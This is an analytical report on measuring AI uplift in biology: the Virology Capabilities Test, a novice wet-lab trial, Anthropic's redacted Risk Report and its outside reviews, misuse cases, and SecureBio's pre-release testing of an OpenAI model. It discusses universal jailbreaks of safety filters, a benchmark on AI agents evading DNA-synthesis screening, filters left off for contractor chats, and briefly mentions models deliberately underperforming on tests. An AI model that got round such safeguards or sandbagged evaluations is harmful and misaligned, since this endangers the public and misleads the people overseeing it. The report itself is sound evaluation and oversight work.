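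Low VCT scores were the most useful for safety decisions because, as Li and colleagues noted about WMDP, low scores are stronger evidence than high ones. Developers of leading models can no longer cite the VCT as evidence that their models lack this skill. Mueller and Donoughe call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question, and *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) announced a review largely about the gap between the two. Trials in real laboratories can test part of that gap.

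The score still has narrower uses. A developer can run the VCT before and after removing hazardous material from the training data to see whether the removal worked. Governments can use the score to estimate how far freely downloadable models lag behind the leading ones. An unexpected drop in the score might also mean that a model is refusing questions or deliberately underperforming.

Publishing high scores also advertises the models. Anthropic wrote that within a year Claude had gone from underperforming world-class experts on the VCT to "comfortably exceeding" them. It was describing a possible danger, but a biologist choosing an AI assistant could read this as a recommendation. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part in the project about using language models. Almost all expected large productivity gains from a model that could match them on such problems, but none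 were using language models in their work. Publicizing the scores could therefore help legitimate scientists as well as attackers.

The attention hazard was probably greatest in 2025, when it was news that AI models could outperform virologists at all. That news also reached lawmakers who could act on it. Mueller and Donoughe report that speakers referred to the VCT throughout a congressional hearing on AI and biology. Now that every leading model does well, an attacker would learn little from one more high score about which model to choose.

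A score is more revealing when it appears beside evidence that the model rarely refuses dangerous requests, so Ackerman and colleagues did not name the open model they tested.

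## Trials of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology

High scores on the Virology Capabilities Test did not show whether a model could help a beginner do real laboratory work. In 2024, RAND had teams plan fictional attacks, and OpenAI gave people written tasks about biological threats. Neither study included laboratory work, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for people with a language model over people with only the internet.

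In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial in a working laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reported that novices in the trial who had AI models were no more likely to complete the main set of tasks than novices who had only the internet. The result surprised many experts, but very few people in either group finished, so it is easy to overstate.

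### How the laboratory trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in the laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each.

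The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three were the core tasks, which together stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

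The tasks were harmless. The virus does not cause disease and cannot multiply on its own, and no task produced the materials for the next, so nobody carried out a complete procedure. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work.

Active Site used models without safety classifiers (filters), so the trial was closer to a test of the models' capabilities than of what the public could obtain from them. The models may still have refused some requests.

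A trial like this can fail if the comparison group secretly uses chatbots. Active Site blocked chatbots on the participants' computers and the laboratory network, and banned participants from studying for the tasks at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

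### What the novices achieved

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with access to models did so, compared with five without. The table combines this result with the success rates from Active Site's own summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
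| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and people with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant, with 80% of those with models succeeding compared with 63% of those without.

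Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, more people reached the step with models than without. The exception was the final step of DNA assembly. In its summary, Active Site reports this result as 16 of 17 steps, apparently because it grouped them differently.

Because so few people had finished, the team used a statistical model to combine the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, under the model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Access to AI might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although the team put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%.

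The trial did not detect a benefit on the measure that the team had registered before the trial began, but this does not prove that there was none. The headline "AI gives novices no advantage" would therefore overstate the result. Registration did prevent the team from later making the favourable result for growing cells its main finding. The headline "AI makes novices 40% more successful" would also be misleading, because the interval around the estimate of 1.4 is wide. That estimate deserves less weight than the registered result because the team chose the analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

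### Why a few completions say so little

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on the number of participants and on how many of them succeed.

Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks. At least 13 people in the group with models would have had to complete them for the difference to be statistically significant under the trial's test. If the models had doubled the number of successes to ten, the official result would still have been "no significant difference".

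Chance also has a large effect on numbers this small. If two more participants with access to models had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% compared with 6.6%.

Completions were rare because each one required success at all three core tasks. In the internet group, the success rates for these tasks were 55%, 18% and 12%. If success at each task had been independent of the others, only about 1% of the group would have completed all three. The actual share was higher, probably because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the rest. The main result may therefore have depended on which group a few talented beginners happened to be in.

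Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. Based on a pilot, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. After the trial, they calculated that at the low success rate they had seen, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

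A larger trial would help, but by a standard formula it would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Recording how far each participant gets, as Active Site did, may be more practical, because many more people complete a single step than a whole sequence. But progress on early steps may never lead to a finished product.

### A study on computers with a much larger effect

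In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported substantial uplift on "in silico" tasks, meaning those done on a computer. The team, which included researchers from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some novices had language models and others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

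Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports accuracy of about 5% without models and 17% with them. Those figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published ratio probably includes a statistical adjustment. If the blog's figures are right, novices with models still got about five in six answers wrong.

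The two studies can both be right. In computer-based tasks, a model can supply the whole answer, which the participant only has to recognise and write down. In the laboratory, the participant also has to follow the advice by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and try again. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because physical skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

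The choice of questions probably widened the gap too. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out questions that a web search can answer, so a group with only the internet was bound to do badly on it, which makes the ratio larger. The laboratory tasks were not filtered this way, and people could learn a good deal about them online.

Problem sets also produce more data, because each participant can answer many questions and every correct answer counts. Active Site's main measure gave no credit to someone who completed only two of the three core tasks. This helps explain why Zhang found a clear effect and the laboratory trial did not.

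The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. Participants sometimes got less help from a model than it could offer, or replaced its right answers with their own wrong ones. An attacker who simply trusted the model might have done better on these tests, but that would be a worse strategy in a laboratory if the model was often wrong.

### What the transcripts revealed

Active Site's trial did not determine whether the novices failed because they lacked tacit knowledge or because the models gave them bad advice. The answer affects forecasts of how much future models will help novices, since newer models may give better advice but can't easily make up for a lack of manual skill.

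Hong and colleagues found some evidence that models gave bad advice. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, in which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked more closely at the participants' conversations with the models. They reported that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Their chart shows that the accuracy of advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

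This makes the trial less reassuring about current models. If much of the failure came from bad advice, a group with 2026 models might do better. The transcripts alone aren't enough to estimate how much better, because a participant who gets good advice still has to follow it. In the original trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check, though some may have used them more because they were stuck.

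The analysis also suggests that participants could not always tell good advice from bad. An experienced biologist might have noticed a wrong recommendation before ordering materials, but a novice might discover it only after a failed experiment, or blame their own technique. Benchmarks usually miss this problem because a computer marks the model's answer and no one has to act on it.

### What each team published and who reviewed it

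Hong and colleagues published the tasks, the standard for passing each one, the results, the statistical plan and the computer code, so readers can see changes that the team made. For example, it lowered the standard for producing the virus after the trial had ended, but before anyone analysing the results knew which participants were in which group.

The trial was published more openly than the Frontier Model Forum recommends, even though the Forum helped pay for it. The Forum's disclosure tiers keep the detailed methods of uplift studies from the public. The harmless tasks made publication easier to justify, and the reassuring result may also have helped.

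The paper's list of available materials leaves out the chat transcripts and does not explain why they are missing. The transcripts could contain personal information, and they would show in detail what the models got right. Checking them would also take a lot of work, since participants with models each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 65,000 in total over the trial.

An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publication and approved it. Two of its ten members represented funders, one from the Forum and one from Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design and that the authors had no competing interests. Even so, the Forum, which AI companies fund, had a say in whether to publish a study of its own members' products. The result suited those companies, so it tested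 this arrangement less than an alarming result would have.

The abstract of Zhang's paper gives the overall result and reports that 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite their safeguards. Because the figure is self-reported, it doesn't show that participants obtained anything dangerous. It could attract attackers, but developers and governments can also learn from it that the safeguards were weak. The abstract doesn't name a model with poor safeguards or describe a way around them, which limits the risk. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test remain private, so the public cannot repeat that part of the study.

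The summary of SecureBio and RAND's analysis describes the models' mistakes by type. Neither that summary nor the abstract of Zhang's paper names anyone who reviewed the decision to publish, though someone may have reviewed it. Unlike the trial's paper alone, the analysis gives outsiders a check on the conversations. The check is not fully independent, since Hong and colleagues thank staff at both SecureBio and RAND for help with the trial.

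### Whether an account of failure helps the next attempt

Explaining why novices failed could show someone else how to succeed, depending on how detailed the explanation is. Suppose most amateurs in a trial fail to repair a pocket watch. The researchers could report that most failures happened during reassembly. They could add that people put the gears back in the wrong order. They could also print the right order, which would give readers instructions for that part of the repair.

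Hong and colleagues reported how many participants reached each step, which shows where beginners get stuck. They described the models' mistakes in general terms, such as recommending unsuitable materials. A would-be attacker could learn from this that DNA assembly was hard for novices and that the models of 2025 were unreliable at it. A trained biologist would already know that assembly is hard for novices, and the finding about the models was out of date within months.

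The team took the most important precaution before the trial began, by choosing a harmless virus and simplifying the tasks. Even a full list of corrections would therefore mainly help someone do routine work in biology. This follows Michael Imperiale's advice to address security concerns before a project starts. These choices also made the trial less realistic. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it can't show whether the novices could have put the steps together.

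Some general lessons would still carry over to dangerous work. The transcript analysis shows that newer models give better advice, and removing technical details does not hide that. But this is also the finding that matters most to people who set safeguards, because it means the reassuring result of the 2025 trial may no longer hold. Withholding it would have left them relying on that result, while an attacker could discover the improvement by trying a new model.

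### A result about models that were already old

Active Site's trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. They got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late for either to make much difference. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, six months after the last session, and it cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which were newer than anything the participants had used. The transcript analysis came out more than 14 months after the last session.

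Luca Righetti, a co-author of both STREAM and the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a trial can run for many weeks after long preparation. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

He proposes running trials about every six months, independently of model releases, and using the results to check what benchmark scores mean. Companies would still run benchmarks on each new model. Once researchers have set up a trial and recruited participants, adding another model costs relatively little. He thinks a shortage of skilled people is a bigger obstacle than money.

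The proposal works only if the developer can still act on a trial's result after releasing the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten its safeguards if a trial shows that the model is more dangerous than expected. For models with public weights, a trial would have to come before the release to be of much use. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) argues that uplift studies are too slow and expensive to replace tests that developers can run on every model.

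Although its results came late, the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not greatly improve what beginners could do in eight weeks. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for the difference in core-task completion runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. That rules out anything close to the 22-point rise the team had planned for.

The result does not rule out a smaller effect that would matter if many people tried. If 1,000 beginners attempted the tasks and 66 succeeded with the internet alone, a rise of 7 percentage points would add 70 successes, more than doubling the total. The result also does not directly measure how much AI helps experts, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

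The trial also gave good reason to doubt that benchmark scores translate directly into laboratory skill. The models included o3, which had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but access to it did not make the novices competent as a group. Later trials now have a baseline, since about 7% of beginners with only the internet completed the core tasks. If a new group using newer models reached 25% under the same conditions, researchers would have strong reason to think the newer models had helped.

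The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's predictions. The forecasters also said that if a future trial found that models multiplied novices' success by five, they would associate that with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

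## Anthropic's redacted risk report and its outside reader

Active Site could publish nearly everything about its trial because the tasks were harmless. A developer explaining why its filters would stop an attacker has a harder time deciding what to publish, because the explanation may reveal the filters' weaknesses. In 2026 Anthropic began publishing such explanations with passages redacted and letting selected outsiders read the full text.

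### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers every publicly available model, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks.

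For each threat, Anthropic must explain how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, give its test results, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and assess the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each report. The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps oversee the company) and staff with regular clearance get the unredacted text. Anthropic says these employees can raise concerns if the public version omits too much.

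The policy gives four reasons for removing a passage: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It adds that there may be others.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusion. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust decides whether the omissions are that serious. Because the definition of "highly capable" is about AI research, Anthropic could remove most of the biology evidence from a report without having to show that evidence to an outsider, as long as its models could not speed up AI research that much.

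In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewer. The Trust had not requested a review by the time the August report came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that it should do so next time at the latest.

### Two verdicts that rest on different evidence

The first Risk Report, from February 2026, focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

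For known weapons, Anthropic was highly uncertain whether its best models could already give significant help to people with basic scientific training, and it did not claim that the model lacked dangerous abilities. The table shows some of the results it listed for Opus 4.6, though several came from other models.

| Test | Result | Comparison | Model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day trial of planning to acquire a bioweapon | 63%, plus or minus 13 points | 25% with internet only | Claude Opus 4 |
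| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | More risk in some steps, but critical errors remained | None | Claude Opus 4 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.89 | Threshold of 0.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.912 | Threshold of 0.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 48.3% | 22.1% for experts | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Anthropic disclosed these substitutions alongside the results. In the planning trial, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group. The threshold was 2.8 times, equivalent to a score of 70%. The margin of error was 13 points, so their true score could have been as high as 76%, and the trial could not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

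Anthropic had already given Opus 4 its stronger safeguards and did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6. It reserves these expensive trials for models that might qualify for lighter protection. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but readers get no direct measurement of how much Opus 4.6 helps people plan.

The conclusion about known weapons therefore depends on the safeguards, mainly Anthropic's filters. Anthropic assumes that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the filters on many different questions without making the answers much worse.

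The public text includes a good deal of evidence about the filters. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month had been looking for one. It had earlier predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none in more than six months. Its searches of private online forums had found none either, but it could not tell whether there were none or it had failed to get into the right forums. It also admitted that it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately.

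For novel weapons, the argument relies on the model's limited abilities. The filters did not yet target all the uses this threat might involve, and Anthropic feared that extending them would hold back useful research. In one trial, experts with PhD-level training wrote protocols for a difficult virology task. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic considered enough to rule out the dangerous ability.

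Other results were less comforting. Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on SecureBio's test of creative biology, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. Anthropic called this test a weak signal because it was unclear what score would indicate danger. It also said it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most to someone developing a new weapon. Without that analysis, neither the company nor its readers can tell how much weight to give each test.

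### Where the redactions fall

Anthropic marked about ten redactions in the section on known weapons and none in the section on novel ones. For most, it explains in a footnote that it removed content "for public safety considerations". The redactions are in passages on the vetting of trusted users, the bounty programme, the search for jailbreaks and the effect of jailbreaks on the quality of answers. One whole subsection on safeguards is missing, though its number remains.

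The test results are public, but Anthropic redacted parts of its account of the safeguards. This is probably the right choice for security, since an attacker would learn more from a description of the vetting process than from a virology score. But the report's conclusion about known weapons depends on the safeguards, so the redactions are in the part of the argument that readers most need to check.

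Anthropic lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model, such as stealing its weights or abusing a trusted customer's account, and explains why it considers most of them unlikely. The seventh entry reads only "[redacted]", which is an especially awkward gap because readers cannot tell what the route is or whether the company has blocked it.

Anthropic gives no reason for the redaction in that entry, or for an item missing from a list of recent changes to the safeguards. Public safety is the likely reason for both, but the policy also allows redactions because of a contract or a trade secret. Adding the reason would take Anthropic almost no effort.

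The numbered gaps are still useful, because readers can see that an argument has eight parts and that one is missing. Anthropic's earlier *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) began with a notice that the full version contained company secrets, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". That last category could cover almost any unflattering draft, and the 2026 policy does not list it as a reason for redaction.

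### SecureBio and METR read the full text

In July 2026 SecureBio published *Review of Anthropic's Unredacted Chemical and Biological Risk Report*, by Andrew Liu. Besides the report itself, Anthropic gave the reviewer non-public data behind the risk assessment and answered follow-up questions. Anthropic's policy did not require the review, because the company considered Opus 4.6 far from able to automate AI research.

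The review is the first of its kind for chemical and biological risk, but not the first overall. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had already assessed an unredacted report on the danger that a model might sabotage the organisation using it. METR received that report on 3 March.

For a full review under the policy, Anthropic can withhold only what it must to obey the law or keep its legal rights. Sensitivity alone is not a good enough reason. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, lists any disagreements, and recommends ways to reduce the risk. The reviewer also has to answer four questions about the redactions:

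- What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Are its stated reasons convincing?
- Do the redactions strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Do any of them matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

These questions are a good standard for judging Liu's review or any later one. The last question is the most useful to an outsider. For example, a reviewer of February's report could say whether the missing seventh route weakened the verdict without revealing what the route was.

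The policy calls for public comments within 30 days of the reviewer receiving the report. SecureBio's review came out about five months after the date on the February report. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.8 and, in May, revised its threshold for novel weapons. The review is therefore best read as a check on Anthropic's reasoning in February. In September, Anthropic disclosed no comparable outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for Claude Mythos 5.1, although outsiders had tested an early version for other dangers.

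### What happens when a reviewer disagrees

In another section of the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted this conclusion but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

In a summary published in May, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about how they used the model, with better-worded questions and more precise answer options.

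METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but its main criticism was that Anthropic had published this rating on evidence that METR considered too weak. A reader who saw only the agreement would miss that criticism, so a useful review needs to judge the conclusion separately from the evidence the company had at the time.

An outside reviewer can publish objections, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review, but cannot stop the company from releasing the model or doing anything else. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the Trust only if their case depends heavily on rival companies' models posing similar risks.

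Confidentiality also limits how well a reviewer can argue in public. If SecureBio thought the seventh route was wide open, it could say that a redacted passage undermined the verdict but could not describe the flaw. Anthropic could reply that the reviewer had misunderstood, and outsiders would have to decide which to believe without seeing the passage. A second reader, chosen by somebody else, could help settle the dispute.

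### How much one trusted reader adds

The value of a favourable review depends on how likely the reviewer is to spot a problem. Suppose one redacted report in ten hides a serious flaw. If a reviewer with full access finds such flaws 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a favourable review cuts the chance of a hidden flaw from 10% to about 4%. A hurried reviewer who finds only 20% of them would cut it to about 8%. Readers therefore need to know how thorough the review was, as they do with STREAM's attestations.

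A second favourable review would lower the 4% to less than 2% if the second reviewer were as good as the first and the two reviewers' mistakes were independent of each other.

SecureBio was well qualified to review the report, but it was partly reviewing its own work. Anthropic had consulted it on the threat models for known weapons. SecureBio had also supplied the Virology Capabilities Test and the test of creative biology, and had helped develop the long virology tasks. It had reason to be frank about the filters and the redactions, but less reason to question whether its own tests measured the right thing.

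Anthropic chooses its reviewers and, under version 3.0, had to consult the board and the Trust first. The reviewing organisation and its reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers should also not belong to a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with AI companies.

The word "entirely" leaves room for partial financial dependence. SecureBio licenses tests to several developers, and a supplier may hesitate to embarrass a customer even if it has other income. The policy also does not specify who pays for the review. Having an independent fund hire the reviewers, or having Anthropic pay a fixed fee in advance, would reduce that pressure. The Trust's power to approve reviewers helps somewhat, although Anthropic still proposes the candidates.

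Even a frank outside reader with the full text can check only what the company knows and has written down. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's disclosure, in the August report, that its biology filters had not covered contractors' conversations with Claude for 11 months. Anthropic said that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the firms that supplied the contractors, and it revised its February verdict.

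The company then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the conversations for harmful biology. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the 378, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

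The sample of 30 is too small to rule out misuse. Even if none of those 30 showed any, as many as about 34 of the 378 could have, at 95% confidence. The search would also have missed anything that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. An outside reviewer would need the transcripts, not just the report, to test that claim.

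### Five cases from real use

In September 2026 Anthropic also published a report on attempts to misuse Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biology cases. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the cases involved bird flu, other viruses and toxins, and the users were working scientists. Anthropic could not be certain whether any of the users intended harm.

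One case from May involved gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an organism to see how the changes affect it. The bird flu papers of 2012 described such work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that a scientist used Claude for a grant application that proposed making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic became more concerned when it found signs that the work was for a military research body.

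Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the company did so because exposure could jeopardise legitimate research. Naming a scientist could also have ruined an innocent person's career, since Anthropic had not established that anyone meant harm. The company shared its findings with government authorities, AI safety organisations and industry partners, broadly in line with the Frontier Model Forum's middle tier.

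These cases show who asks a model for help and how they respond to a refusal. Tests cannot show this because they measure whether a model could help an invented attacker. In the May case, Claude refused at first, and the user tried to switch to less restricted models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people rarely ask a model outright to build a weapon. They ask for specialised help in small steps, which a test made up of openly dangerous questions would miss.

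The cases also show a weakness in the earlier safeguards. Anthropic had aimed them mainly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, because it believed its 2025 models could not meaningfully help experts with dangerous research. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "cannot make that same assurance" for today's models. Claude Fable 5 therefore restricts a much wider range of dual-use research.

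Anthropic's response included limiting some suspicious accounts to older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In February, Anthropic had put both models in the group with lighter safeguards and no real-time biology filters. It argued that the models added little catastrophic risk even if someone had full access to them. That may be right, but people with Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as the comparison group in the planning trial.

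### What outsiders could not check

The five cases do not show how common such requests are. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic said it had picked its most notable cases and that they were not typical misuse. It had also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. In a passage quoted by The Western Journal, Anthropic says most of these were "ordinary civilian science" and only some had notable dual-use potential, although Scripps News described all 35 as potentially concerning.

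Readers also could not check how Anthropic linked a user to a military institute, or how many legitimate scientists it blocked by mistake. They could not tell whether Claude's answers had advanced anyone's work, because the report had no comparison group. Anthropic cannot count the people it failed to detect, so a rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how readers interpret the cases. Blocking five suspicious projects makes its safeguards look effective, and the suggestion that scientists went to such lengths to use Claude makes the model look capable. The company argued that AI providers will increasingly see threats that governments cannot. That is a good reason for it to publish, but it also means that few others can contradict it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stressed that the company had blocked the users voluntarily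 and that no legal guardrails existed.

An outside reader with access to the case files could also confirm that the evidence supported each account, and could compare the five published cases with a random sample of the rest. Without naming anyone, the reader could publish the share of blocked users who appeared to be doing ordinary research. That number would help biologists judge how much the stronger safeguards hinder their work, and would be of little use to an attacker.

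## SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra and who controls an outside tester's findings

When SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it relied mostly on evidence that Anthropic had collected. OpenAI let SecureBio test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so SecureBio could collect its own evidence on that model. SecureBio found that one of the model's safeguards had almost stopped working on a high-risk task. OpenAI supplied a corrected version before launch, and SecureBio published its account two weeks after launch.

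### From first access to publication

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gives SecureBio access to the model |
| 30 October | SecureBio sends OpenAI its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated configurations that it is considering for launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary and links to its full technical report |

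Four days is a short time to test a model, but SecureBio's early findings gave OpenAI 18 days to act before the launch. OpenAI would have had only four days if SecureBio had held all its findings for the final report.

SecureBio had even less time with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, which it could use for only one week in April. It reported that it had not systematically tested whether users could get around the model's safeguards, so it was unsure how well they would hold up against a highly motivated user.

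### One checkpoint, several results

The variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested shared the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) but had different safeguards. The table shows how often each variant refused requests on Advanced Screening Evasion, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent could get past the checks that DNA synthesis companies make on orders.

| Variant | Model-level refusals | System-level filters | Requests refused |
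|---|---|---|---|
| Early variant, filters off | On | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant, filters off | On | Off | 100% |
| "Railfree" variant, never released | Off | Off | 0% |
| Production variants (three configurations) | On | On | 100% |

Testing the railfree variant shows what the model can do, and testing the production variants shows what an ordinary user would get. Testing with only the filters off shows how much protection would remain if someone bypassed them.

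The variants' refusal rates ranged from 0% to 100%, but their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test were all between about 59% and 62%. This would be expected if the safeguards change which questions the model answers but not its underlying knowledge.

A developer can also change a model's refusal rate without retraining it, as Infobae reported of GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI may have fixed GPT-6.2 Astra in a similar way or trained it further. Outsiders have reason to ask which, because a refusal that depends on a setting may be easier to undo than one that comes from training.

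### What the capability scores leave out

SecureBio concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was highly capable but not a distinct step up from earlier models. Besides its small gain on the virology test, the model scored modestly higher on a test about high-concern human pathogens. It scored lower on a test of molecular biology methods and on World-Class Biology, which covers very specialised knowledge.

World-Class Biology is also the test on which OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score after the mix-up over web search. It made the correction on 30 October, the day it received SecureBio's first findings on the new model. Comparing the new model's score with GPT-6 Astra's uncorrected one would have overstated the decline by 2.4 points.

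SecureBio also ran two agentic tests. In one, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. The railfree variant achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, so it beat the original on at least one task. On the screening benchmark, it scored 69.8%, below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8% without safeguards.

SecureBio's knowledge scores are refusal-corrected, meaning they leave out refused questions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives two scores on the same virology questions, 55.78% if refusals count as failures and 63.11% if they count as successes. The difference implies that the model refused about 7.3% of the questions. Leaving those out gives 55.78 ÷ 92.67, or about 60%, close to the roughly 58% that SecureBio measured. Differences in test settings could explain the rest. Readers can reconcile the figures only because both organisations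 explain how they treat refusals.

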